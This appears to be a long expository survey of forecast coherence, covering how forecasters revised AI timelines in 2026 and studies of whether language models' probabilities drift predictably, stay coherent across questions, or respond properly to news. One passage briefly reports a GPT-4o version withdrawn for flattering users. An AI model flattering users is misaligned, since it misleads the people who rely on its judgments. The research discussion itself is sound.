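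If the people, the question and the analysis all stay the same, the revisions may reflect one large, shared surprise. The November 2026 update looks like such a case. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this much acceleration by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. A coherent forecaster can revise sharply after a 4% event, and one such event is weak evidence that 4% was too low.

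If people update too slowly, by contrast, their forecasts should still be too low after the surprise. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one problem on that list, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

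These errors are all in the same direction, but they may have a single cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is sensible for someone who thinks both trends are equally likely. When the faster trend continued, his forecasts were too low on several benchmarks, but together those misses are little more evidence than one miss would be.

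Todd says his forecasts improved after the surprise, once he had accepted the faster trend. But in spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. This suggests the panel was still adjusting too slowly, though it is only one question. However, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check of 259 questions, found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred.

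### Extrapolating one's own revisions

The compiler of the timelines visualization recorded that forecasters had all moved earlier in 2026, and took the pattern as evidence "that I should update now". This is right if the revisions came from slow updating. Someone who knows she has lagged behind the evidence on many questions, and has no reason to think she has stopped, can expect to move further in the same direction. Waiting for the next model to appear only makes her forecasts worse in the meantime.

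The case for worrying more now is even stronger if she can identify her mistake. Todd realized that he had misread benchmarks, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Correcting this mistake changed his forecasts immediately, and the correction would have been right even if he had next revised them in the opposite direction for other reasons.

Without such a diagnosis, a run of revisions is a poor guide to the next one. Anyone who projected the forecasters' moves of 2023 and 2024 forward would have missed the reversal in 2025, and doing the same with the moves of 2025 would have missed the reversal in 2026. Short runs are also common by chance. A forecaster equally likely to move up or down has a one-in-eight chance of making four revisions all in the same direction. A run shared by a dozen forecasters is not much more significant, because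 they have read the same news.

Extrapolation can also give absurd results. The AI Impacts median forecast fell by 13 years in about 14 months. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached the current date in late 2025, and researchers would have had to say that machines could already do every human task better and more cheaply.

A person who can't tell whether she updates too slowly can still allow for the possibility. Suppose her credence in an AI catastrophe is 10% and each of her last few revisions added about three points. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she is updating too slowly and will add another three points, and otherwise expects no change on average, she should move to 11% now.

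Someone who comes to think her old estimate was badly wrong should feel free to abandon it. If she started at 0.00002% and now finds 20% plausible, she should originally have given at most a one-in-a-million chance to moving that far. She could conclude that the new figure must be a mistake, but Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the old one was far too low and that she had never thought carefully about how it might change. He advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate.

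## Do language models' probabilities drift predictably as they reason?

The probability a language model gives can change as it repeats an answer, writes out its reasoning or reads the news. Some of this change is predictable in most of the models researchers have tested for it. For example, when models reason step by step, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, whereas Augenblick and Rabin found that human forecasters' probabilities drift toward 50%. It is less clear whether the early probability or the late one is wrong, and most of the tests used models that are small or now old.

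### Drift without new information

The cleanest test checks whether a model's predictions drift when it receives no new data. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a drug company halfway through a trial of a headache pill, with results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company asks a language model how likely the next patient is to recover. It could also have the model invent results for several more patients, add them to the prompt, and then ask. If the company repeats this many times, the average answer should match the original, because the invented results add no new information. If the model gives 60% at first but averages 65% after inventing patients, the invented results have shifted its prediction as if they were real evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

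Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple random sequences, so they knew the process that generated the data. The average prediction could hold steady over short stretches of data the models invented, but it drifted over longer stretches. They concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They also warned that a model's prediction could depend on whether it fills in data for patient 51 or patient 100 first, even though the order of patients in a trial is irrelevant.

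Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the rule, but argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* for the weaker claim that models are Bayesian on average. If so, the prediction from a single prompt could still be misleading, but the company could get a more coherent answer by averaging the predictions over many random orderings of its patients.

Because few people ask a language model to continue random sequences, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked a model to list 100 answers to one question, choosing each letter at random according to its own probabilities, and recorded its token probabilities for every option at every line. If the model gives option C a 60% probability on the first line, its probability for C on the fiftieth line should also average 60% across many such lists.

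With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average probabilities shifted over about the first five lines and then settled. The earlier finding was the reverse, with short stretches steady and long ones drifting, but the tasks differ too much for one result to overturn the other. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers provide the model with evidence of its own uncertainty, and that a few lines don't provide clear enough evidence, but they say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

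Two fixes both greatly reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. The simpler one is to ask the question several times in the ordinary way and put the resulting "seed answers" at the top of the list. The other is further training with a self-consistency loss, a penalty that pushes the model's predictions for early lines toward the averages it reaches a few lines later. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option on three sets of questions.

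| Method | General exam questions | School science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| List, no repair | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| List, five seed answers | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Further training, one seed answer | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Further training, five seed answers | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Kim and colleagues treat the probabilities the model settles on as its true belief. But without seed answers, the settled answers were 28 percentage points less accurate on common-sense questions than an ordinary reply. Asking for a list seems to have damaged the model's judgment, and seed answers mostly undid the damage. With five seed answers, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on common-sense questions also rose, from 56.0% to 75.2%. Further training was meant to make seeds unnecessary, but all the accuracy figures for the further-trained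 model come from tests with at least one seed.

The repairs also had mixed effects on calibration. With further training and five seed answers, Llama's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on all three tests than it did in ordinary replies. For another small model, OLMo 3 7B, the same combination slightly worsened the Brier score on the general exam questions, from 0.693 to 0.718. These scores add up the squared errors for all four options, so they run higher than scores for yes-or-no forecasts. Kim and colleagues stress that a steady belief can still be wrong. Training a model to match its later predictions helps only if the later ones are better.

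### The Martingale Score

Reasoning is more likely than repetition to turn up a consideration missing from a model's initial estimate. But if that estimate already makes sensible allowance for what reasoning might turn up, no one should be able to predict from the initial probability alone which way it will move.

To test this, He and colleagues had GPT-4o read other models' reasoning and give a probability after every step. Across many questions, they regressed the change in probability at the next step on the current probability, as researchers do with human forecasts. The slope, which should be close to zero, is the Martingale Score.

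They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite strangers to argue against their views. For the rest, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model without special instructions, with instructions to be critical of its own opinion, and with instructions to argue only for what it already believed.

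With chain of thought, 51 of the resulting 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores, 48 of them significantly so. The reported mean was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review mean matches the individual scores only if three negative scores are treated as positive. With their signs kept, it is 0.057.

A slope of 0.1 means that a claim with probability 0.8 gains 0.06 more at the next step than a claim with probability 0.2. If claims at 0.5 don't change on average, 0.8 rises to 0.83 and 0.2 falls to 0.17. After five steps at this rate, the two claims would be at 0.98 and 0.02. At the slope of 0.037 found in forecasting, they would be at 0.86 and 0.14. The score doesn't measure changes that are the same for every claim, so a model whose probabilities all rose by ten percentage points at each step would score zero.

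Instructions mattered most in forecasting, where the average score was 0.031 without special instructions, 0.018 when the model was told to be self-critical, and 0.062 when it was told to argue one side. On the other two subjects, asking for self-criticism did not clearly help. All three negative scores come from paper review when the model was told to argue one side, which is odd if the score measures stubbornness. The models may have committed to an extreme verdict in their first sentence, so that later steps could only soften it.

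He and colleagues also had two copies of the same model debate each other from opposite sides. The table gives the average scores, with their signs kept.

| Subject | Chain of thought: positive scores | Chain of thought: average | Debate: positive scores | Debate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.04 | 6 of 18 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 0.07 |
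| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.14 |

A regression on all the data leads He and colleagues to conclude that debate reduces the drift. Debate seems to remove the drift in forecasting, since none of the 18 debate scores there differs significantly from zero. But in paper review, the average score is higher with debate than with chain of thought. A turn in a debate may contain more argument than one step of reasoning, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

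### Entrenchment or early caution?

He et al. call the drift "belief entrenchment". They interpret it as similar to human confirmation bias, with a model starting from an opinion and then searching for reasons to hold it more firmly.

A less worrying explanation is that many models open with a balanced introduction whatever probability they assign to a claim. Suppose a model's probability is 0.8 for one claim and 0.2 for another, but it begins both answers by saying that there are good points on each side. A reader might infer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after the first paragraph, and 0.8 and 0.2 by the end. The slope would be positive even though the model's probabilities never changed.

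In both cases the text breaks the rule, because anyone who knew the pattern could predict where it was heading. A user should discount the conclusion if the model becomes overconfident as it reasons, but should ignore the introduction and trust the conclusion if the model is merely cautious at the start.

The forecasting results favour entrenchment, because the outcomes show which probabilities were accurate. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25, which is worse. If the models were only slow to reveal a good opinion, there would be no reason to expect worse forecasts with more drift. He and colleagues still found this link after controlling for the model, the use of debate and the instructions, which could both increase drift and worsen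 forecasts if they told a model to argue one side. They did not find the link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic.

They also found that, averaged over all the steps, reasoning moved probabilities slightly closer to the truth. A model can gain a little real information from reasoning and still become more confident than that information justifies. The drift was largest on r/ChangeMyView, where there are no outcomes to check the probabilities against, so it is hard to tell whether that drift reflects real information or unjustified confidence.

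In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o gave its own probability as an independent observer, so the score describes how a reader's opinion would move. Random errors in these probabilities can't explain the positive scores, because such errors push the slope below zero, as they do with human forecasts. Hindsight could explain some of the positive scores, because GPT-4o received the whole chain of reasoning at once and filled in a probability for each step. The instructions told it to consider only the steps so far, but it could see how the argument would end.

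Suppose the true readings form a martingale, and a tenth of each coming change leaks into the reading before it. The slope will be about 0.09 if the changes vary as widely as the probabilities do, and smaller if the changes are smaller, as they probably are for single steps. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove this leak. Asking the model itself for a probability before and after it reasons would also help distinguish early caution from entrenchment.

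The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the measured size of the drift may be out of date. DeepSeek R1 drifted significantly less than the others, and its changes were more likely to move toward the truth. Of the six, only R1 is known for learning to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Leading models now learn this way too, so they may drift less, but He and colleagues did not study such training systematically. They also ran a few tests on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Without special instructions, it scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, almost the same as the version that replaced it, so this measure may not detect a tendency to agree with users.

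### Drift as evidence comes in

Models that read the news or search the web have a better reason to revise their probabilities, because they receive new information. But they may react to it too little, too much or too late, and each of these errors makes their next revision partly predictable.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models react too little to news. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and used forecasters' comments as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched for a related news article from the week before, yielding 1,613 question-article pairs. A model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the day the question opened, then again as of the day of the article, with the headline in its prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's rating with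 the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They didn't use the final outcome because a forecaster can respond correctly to news even if the event then turns out differently.

The six models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time, while random guessing would match it about 33% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also judged the models' changes far too small. Models trained to reason did better than their ordinary counterparts. The best of them matched the crowd 49% of the time when it had to name only the direction, which suggests that part of the difficulty is turning an opinion into a probability.

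The test's design accounts for part of this apparent sluggishness. A model that answers on a ten-point scale can't report a change from 60% to 63%. The crowd had also reacted to everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw a single headline. But when Yuan and colleagues supplied all the articles up to that date, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often, and more often predicted a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed.

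Larger models show a different problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) introduces the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a program in which a language model searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against. In one run, the model estimated whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It began at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 after learning of President Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico, stayed there for seven steps, and dropped to 0.28 in its final answer. The site did not display the name before the deadline.

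The squared changes in this run, including the last step to zero, add up to 0.78, about three times the total expected from a coherent forecaster who starts at 50%. The sum is still below Augenblick and Rabin's cutoff for a single record, so one run proves little, but a forecaster whose runs usually looked like this would be overreacting.

The seven steps at 0.65 are more revealing. Most of the searches in those steps were inconclusive. If finding the new name on the site would have raised the model's probability, each failure to find it should have lowered it a little. By the ninth step the model had also read that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which are slow to update, yet its probability stayed at 0.65. The fall to 0.28 came with no new search result, and someone watching the run could have predicted it. Murphy explains the fall as the model finally putting together two concerns it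 had already noticed.

Murphy notes that these probabilities may not meet the consistency conditions for proper Bayesian inference. To see whether a stricter method would do better, he had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. He then turned the ratio of the two ratings into a change in log-odds, as Bayes' theorem requires. On 80 questions, the best version of this method did worse than having the model simply write down a new probability, with a Brier score of about 0.12 compared with about 0.09. That version counted each piece of evidence at only 35% of its rated weight, a sensible discount because news stories often repeat the same facts.

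Writing down the probability at every step improved the forecasts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those of GPT-5.4. The Gemini models' forecasts on prediction-market questions also varied less between runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such revisions can be improvements. Its 35-billion-parameter DeepForecaster models search for a while, write a summary that includes their current probabilities, discard their other notes and continue from the summary. In training, another model graded each stretch of work without access to the outcome, and gave lower grades for changes in probability that the evidence did not support.

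They trained two versions with different reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table compares the Brier scores of the first and last summaries on three sets of questions.

| Questions | PPO version: first | PPO version: last | GRPO version: first | GRPO version: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
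| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

The forecasts improved in five of the six cases. The PPO version improved little more in the last quarter of the search. These averages don't show whether anyone could have predicted the direction of the revisions. Chai and colleagues recorded the probabilities needed to calculate a Martingale Score, as did Murphy, but neither study reports one.

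Some individual revisions were very large. When asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, the PPO version first gave a probability of 0.98 because it had found a report of a higher price. It lowered this to 0.45 after reasoning that the high might have come before the period that counted. The price did not reach $188 in that period. A coherent forecaster at 0.98 should expect at most a 3.6% chance of ever falling to 0.45 or below. Chai and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a useful correction, so it isn't evidence of how often such falls occur. If such falls are common, the initial probabilities are too extreme.

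### When confidence should rise

Models tend to grow more confident as they work, but this is not predictable updating, because confidence is different from the probability of a particular claim. A forecaster's confidence is the probability she gives to whichever side she favours, so it is never below 50%.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.3. Its expected probability is still 0.6. But at 0.9 it is 90% confident that the event will happen, and at 0.3 it is 70% confident that it won't. Its expected confidence therefore rises from 60% to 80%, even though its probability doesn't drift predictably in either direction.

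All of this rise comes from the chance of changing sides. If the model were equally likely to move to 0.7 or 0.5, its expected confidence would stay at 60%. In general, for a coherent forecaster,

expected rise in confidence = 2 × expected distance past 50%,

where the distance is zero if she stays on the same side. In the first example, the model has a 50% chance of ending 0.2 past the midpoint. The expected distance is 0.1, and doubling it gives the 20 points.

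If a model's confidence keeps rising while its forecasts almost never cross 50%, its updates are predictable. The drift that He and colleagues found fits this pattern when 0.8 goes to 0.83 and 0.2 goes to 0.17. On ForecastBench, the confidence of DeepForecaster's GRPO version rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. For a coherent forecaster to show the same rise, its forecasts would have to end an average of about 2.6 points past 50% on the opposite side, counting those that didn't cross as zero. This would happen if, for example, one forecast in ten crossed and ended 26 points past 50%. Chai and colleagues don't report how many of DeepForecaster's forecasts crossed.

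These results do show that the GRPO version's extra confidence was unjustified. If a calibrated forecaster's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% on every question, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, would fall by about 0.023. The GRPO version's score instead rose by 0.007. On the Polymarket questions, the same model's Brier score fell by about 0.03 while its confidence rose by less than two points, so the problem doesn't appear on every question set.

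Other agents in the study seem to end up overconfident. On the Polymarket questions, GPT-5.5 was right in 79% of the about 43 forecasts where its confidence was above 80%, and the untrained version of DeepForecaster was right in 77% of about 53. When market prices implied the same level of confidence, they were right 95% of the time. The two models' samples are small, but they suggest that for some newer models the late probability is the one to distrust, as the entrenchment reading implies.

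In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. At each point in a model's reasoning, they measured the probability of its eventual answer. In one example, a model misread a length of two inches as three. Its probability for the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

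This kind of rise in confidence doesn't prove an error, because the researchers chose which answer to track after seeing which one the model ended up favouring. A coherent reasoner who starts at 50% on each of two answers and runs one test that is right 80% of the time will always end up 80% confident in the answer the test supports. Her confidence in that answer will therefore always rise from 50% to 80%.

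The stronger evidence is that confidence became less informative. Without reasoning, the models' token probabilities were often the best guide to which answers were right. With reasoning, accuracy usually improved, but the probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Welch and colleagues explain that by the time a model writes its answer, the reasoning has already revealed it, so the token probability mostly measures whether the answer fits the preceding text. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length does not explain the change.

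Agreement between separate attempts, by contrast, remained a good guide to accuracy when the models reasoned, and often became a better one. Welch and colleagues measured it by having each model answer the same question ten times and counting how many answers matched the most common one. After reasoning its way to "three inches", a model may give that answer a probability close to 100%, but if four of its ten attempts reach a different length, a user has good reason to doubt it.

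## Do language models' probabilities agree with what they say they would believe on learning more?

Language models often give a claim one probability when asked about it directly and imply a different one when asked what they would believe on learning more. In the best models of 2026, this mismatch is small, at least on short problems that contain all the relevant facts. Unlike drift within a chain of reasoning, it can be detected without observing the model change its mind.

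### Four questions and a sure profit

Suppose a researcher opens four separate chats with a model. She asks how likely it is that a central bank will cut interest rates by June (A), and how likely it is that unemployment will pass 5% by April (E). She also asks how likely a cut is if unemployment passes 5%, and how likely it is if unemployment doesn't. The model gives E a probability of 0.3. It gives A a probability of 0.8 on the supposition of E and 0.4 on the supposition of not-E. By the law of total probability, these three answers imply

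P(A) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the model answers the direct question with 0.40, its four answers are incoherent. They also imply a predictable update: if the model responds to the unemployment figures as its answers indicate, its credence will rise by 12 points on average.

A trader who can bet at the model's probabilities can earn that gap as profit. She buys a ticket from the model for 40 cents that pays $1 if rates are cut. She sells the model two more tickets with the same payout, one for 80 cents that is refunded unless unemployment passes 5%, and one for 40 cents that is refunded if it does. She also sells it a ticket that pays 40 cents if unemployment passes 5%, for 12 cents, the fair price at the model's probabilities.

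| Unemployment passes 5% | Rates cut | Ticket bought | Conditional ticket sold | Unemployment ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +$0.60 | −$0.20 | −$0.28 | +$0.12 |
| Yes | No | −$0.40 | +$0.80 | −$0.28 | +$0.12 |
| No | Yes | +$0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.12 | +$0.12 |
| No | No | −$0.40 | +$0.40 | +$0.12 | +$0.12 |

She places all these bets today, so unlike the bets against Nora, they don't depend on what anyone's credence will be tomorrow.

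The profit doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model could make its answers coherent by raising its direct answer to 0.52, or by lowering its credence in a cut without high unemployment from 0.4 to about 0.23.

### How large the mismatches are

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran the first systematic version of this test. They collected questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the model each question separately. One of their ten checks, "expected evidence", consists of the four questions above. Another checks whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

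Paleka and colleagues scored each set of answers by the profit a trader could guarantee. If prices stayed fixed, she could repeat the same bets forever and make unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency. They therefore had her trade against a simulated market maker that starts from the model's probabilities and moves its prices as she buys. A set failed if her guaranteed profit was at least what she could make from a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The 12-point gap in the interest-rate example fails by this standard, but an eight-point gap would pass.

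OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the expected-evidence check on 47% of the sets from forecasting sites and 45% of those from news articles. It failed the negation check more often, at 58% and 52% respectively.

Newer models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on problems with a hidden fact that the model must infer. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model is given the sources' track records and how often careful and careless sources are right. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One source, a newspaper that denies the plant will close, has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Averaging these two, weighted by how likely the newspaper is to be careful or careless,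 also gives 0.307. A model can get all four numbers wrong and still be coherent if its own numbers are related in this way.

Potash measures the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the weighted average. He averages the probabilities before converting them, which avoids the drift that comes from averaging log-odds. In the interest-rate example, the gap between 0.40 and 0.52 is 0.49. The seven models' average gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. For the best two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than two percentage points.

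The gaps were close to zero on the simpler problems that stated every number, because those require only a calculation. They were largest on problems that involved a claim with several linked parts and used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The average gap on these problems was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The differences between models can be much larger than this. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in a separate session for each event, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. They computed the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers at once. One model gave 40% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the next, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. A trader who spreads $1 of stakes over three bets gains about 1.1 cents from these answers, whatever the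 stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A trader could make 20 cents per dollar from a model that gives 70% to an event and 70% to its negation. Andrews and Sarkar tested whether a model's current probabilities are consistent with each other. They asked no conditional questions, so their results are not direct evidence about what a model would believe on learning more.

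Training a model to give good probabilities doesn't guarantee coherence either. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and its developer says it was trained for calibrated decisions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked it about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. Calibration tests usually cover one form of question at a time, so they can miss this kind of error.

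### Unstable answers and lasting disagreements

A model whose answers vary a little each time will rarely be perfectly coherent, even if it has no consistent bias. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings. Suppose the gaps between a model's direct answer and its weighted average are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 across the three wordings. They average zero, so the model's answers are unstable but not consistently biased. If the gaps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the disagreement persists across wordings. Potash estimated the size of this persistent gap after subtracting the noise that remains after averaging over three wordings.

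| Model | Average gap | Lasting part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

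The lasting part can exceed the average gap because it is estimated from fewer questions and weights large gaps more heavily. The estimates are rough with so few questions, and only those for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but asking each model several times and averaging its answers should remove much of GLM's incoherence and leave a large part of Gemini's. No fixed correction would remove what remains, because Gemini's lasting gaps mostly differ in size and direction from one problem to the next.

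Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many ways. Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model, and the answers to wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. All seven models did some reasoning, so these results don't show that they would have done as well without any.

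Irrelevant details can make a coherent model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from an imaginary user to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models they tested. Most of the notes raised its guaranteed loss, in the worst cases about tenfold. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect. Two of the most harmful notes were a guess that the probability was around 70%, which the user admitted was uninformed, and a remark that the user felt optimistic. A model might reasonably treat optimism as weak evidence about a stock, but it should then adjust all 14 answers to keep them consistent. The guess of 70% came with every question, so it may have shifted the probabilities of an event and its negation in the same direction.

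Randomness doesn't explain this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were the same all five times. Asking in separate sessions seems to matter more. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same with forecasting questions. In separate chats, the three models tested broke most of the rules more than half the time. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

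Coherence is easier to achieve within a chat than across separate chats, because a model can use its earlier answers to calculate one that fits. In the interest-rate example, it could answer 0.52 without having any independent opinion about a rate cut. When a person asks only a single question, the model has no earlier answers to use. Separate chats differ from Christensen's husband and wife, who don't have to agree with each other, because users rely on a model as one adviser. Its answer shouldn't depend on what else they happened to ask.

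### Coherent models and accurate models

Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues found that the link between coherence and accuracy depends on the check. The table gives the correlation across models between the trader's profit on each check and the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a high correlation means that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. The table also shows whether a model would pass each check by answering 50% to every question.

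| Check | Rule | Would 50% every time pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
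| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The law of total probability | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Results on the conditional checks correlate strongly with accuracy, but results on the expected-evidence check correlate weakly. With a second, statistical measure of incoherence, the correlation for expected evidence was 0.77 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.06 on news questions. Part of any correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited range of models.

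A likely reason for the difference is that a model can pass some checks by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. By the rules in the table, it would pass seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not the 0.5 it would answer. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are among the four with the highest correlations.

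The expected-evidence check also can't detect a failure to update, because it only tests whether updates balance. A model that gives a rate cut a probability of 0.4 when asked directly, and the same probability whether or not unemployment passes 5%, will pass no matter how relevant unemployment is.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a model's answers with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original one and gets the model's answer to each. It then replaces the answers with the prices a trader would set to make the largest guaranteed profit. These prices are coherent, and the program reports the one for the original question as the new answer. For two paraphrases, the new answer is the average of the model's two answers in log-odds. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds of repair. The model's Brier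 score without repair was 0.185.

| Check used for the repair | Failures on that check before | Failures after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 3% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 20% | 0.173 |

The negation repair worked well on negation but made the forecasts less accurate and roughly doubled the trader's profit on the conditional check. The expected-evidence repair reduced failures on its own check only a little, but it lowered the trader's average profit on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program doesn't reliably improve forecasts or coherence on other checks. That caution seems right for one small model. The gain might come just from considering more questions, and they recommend a comparison with a model that considers the same related questions before answering.

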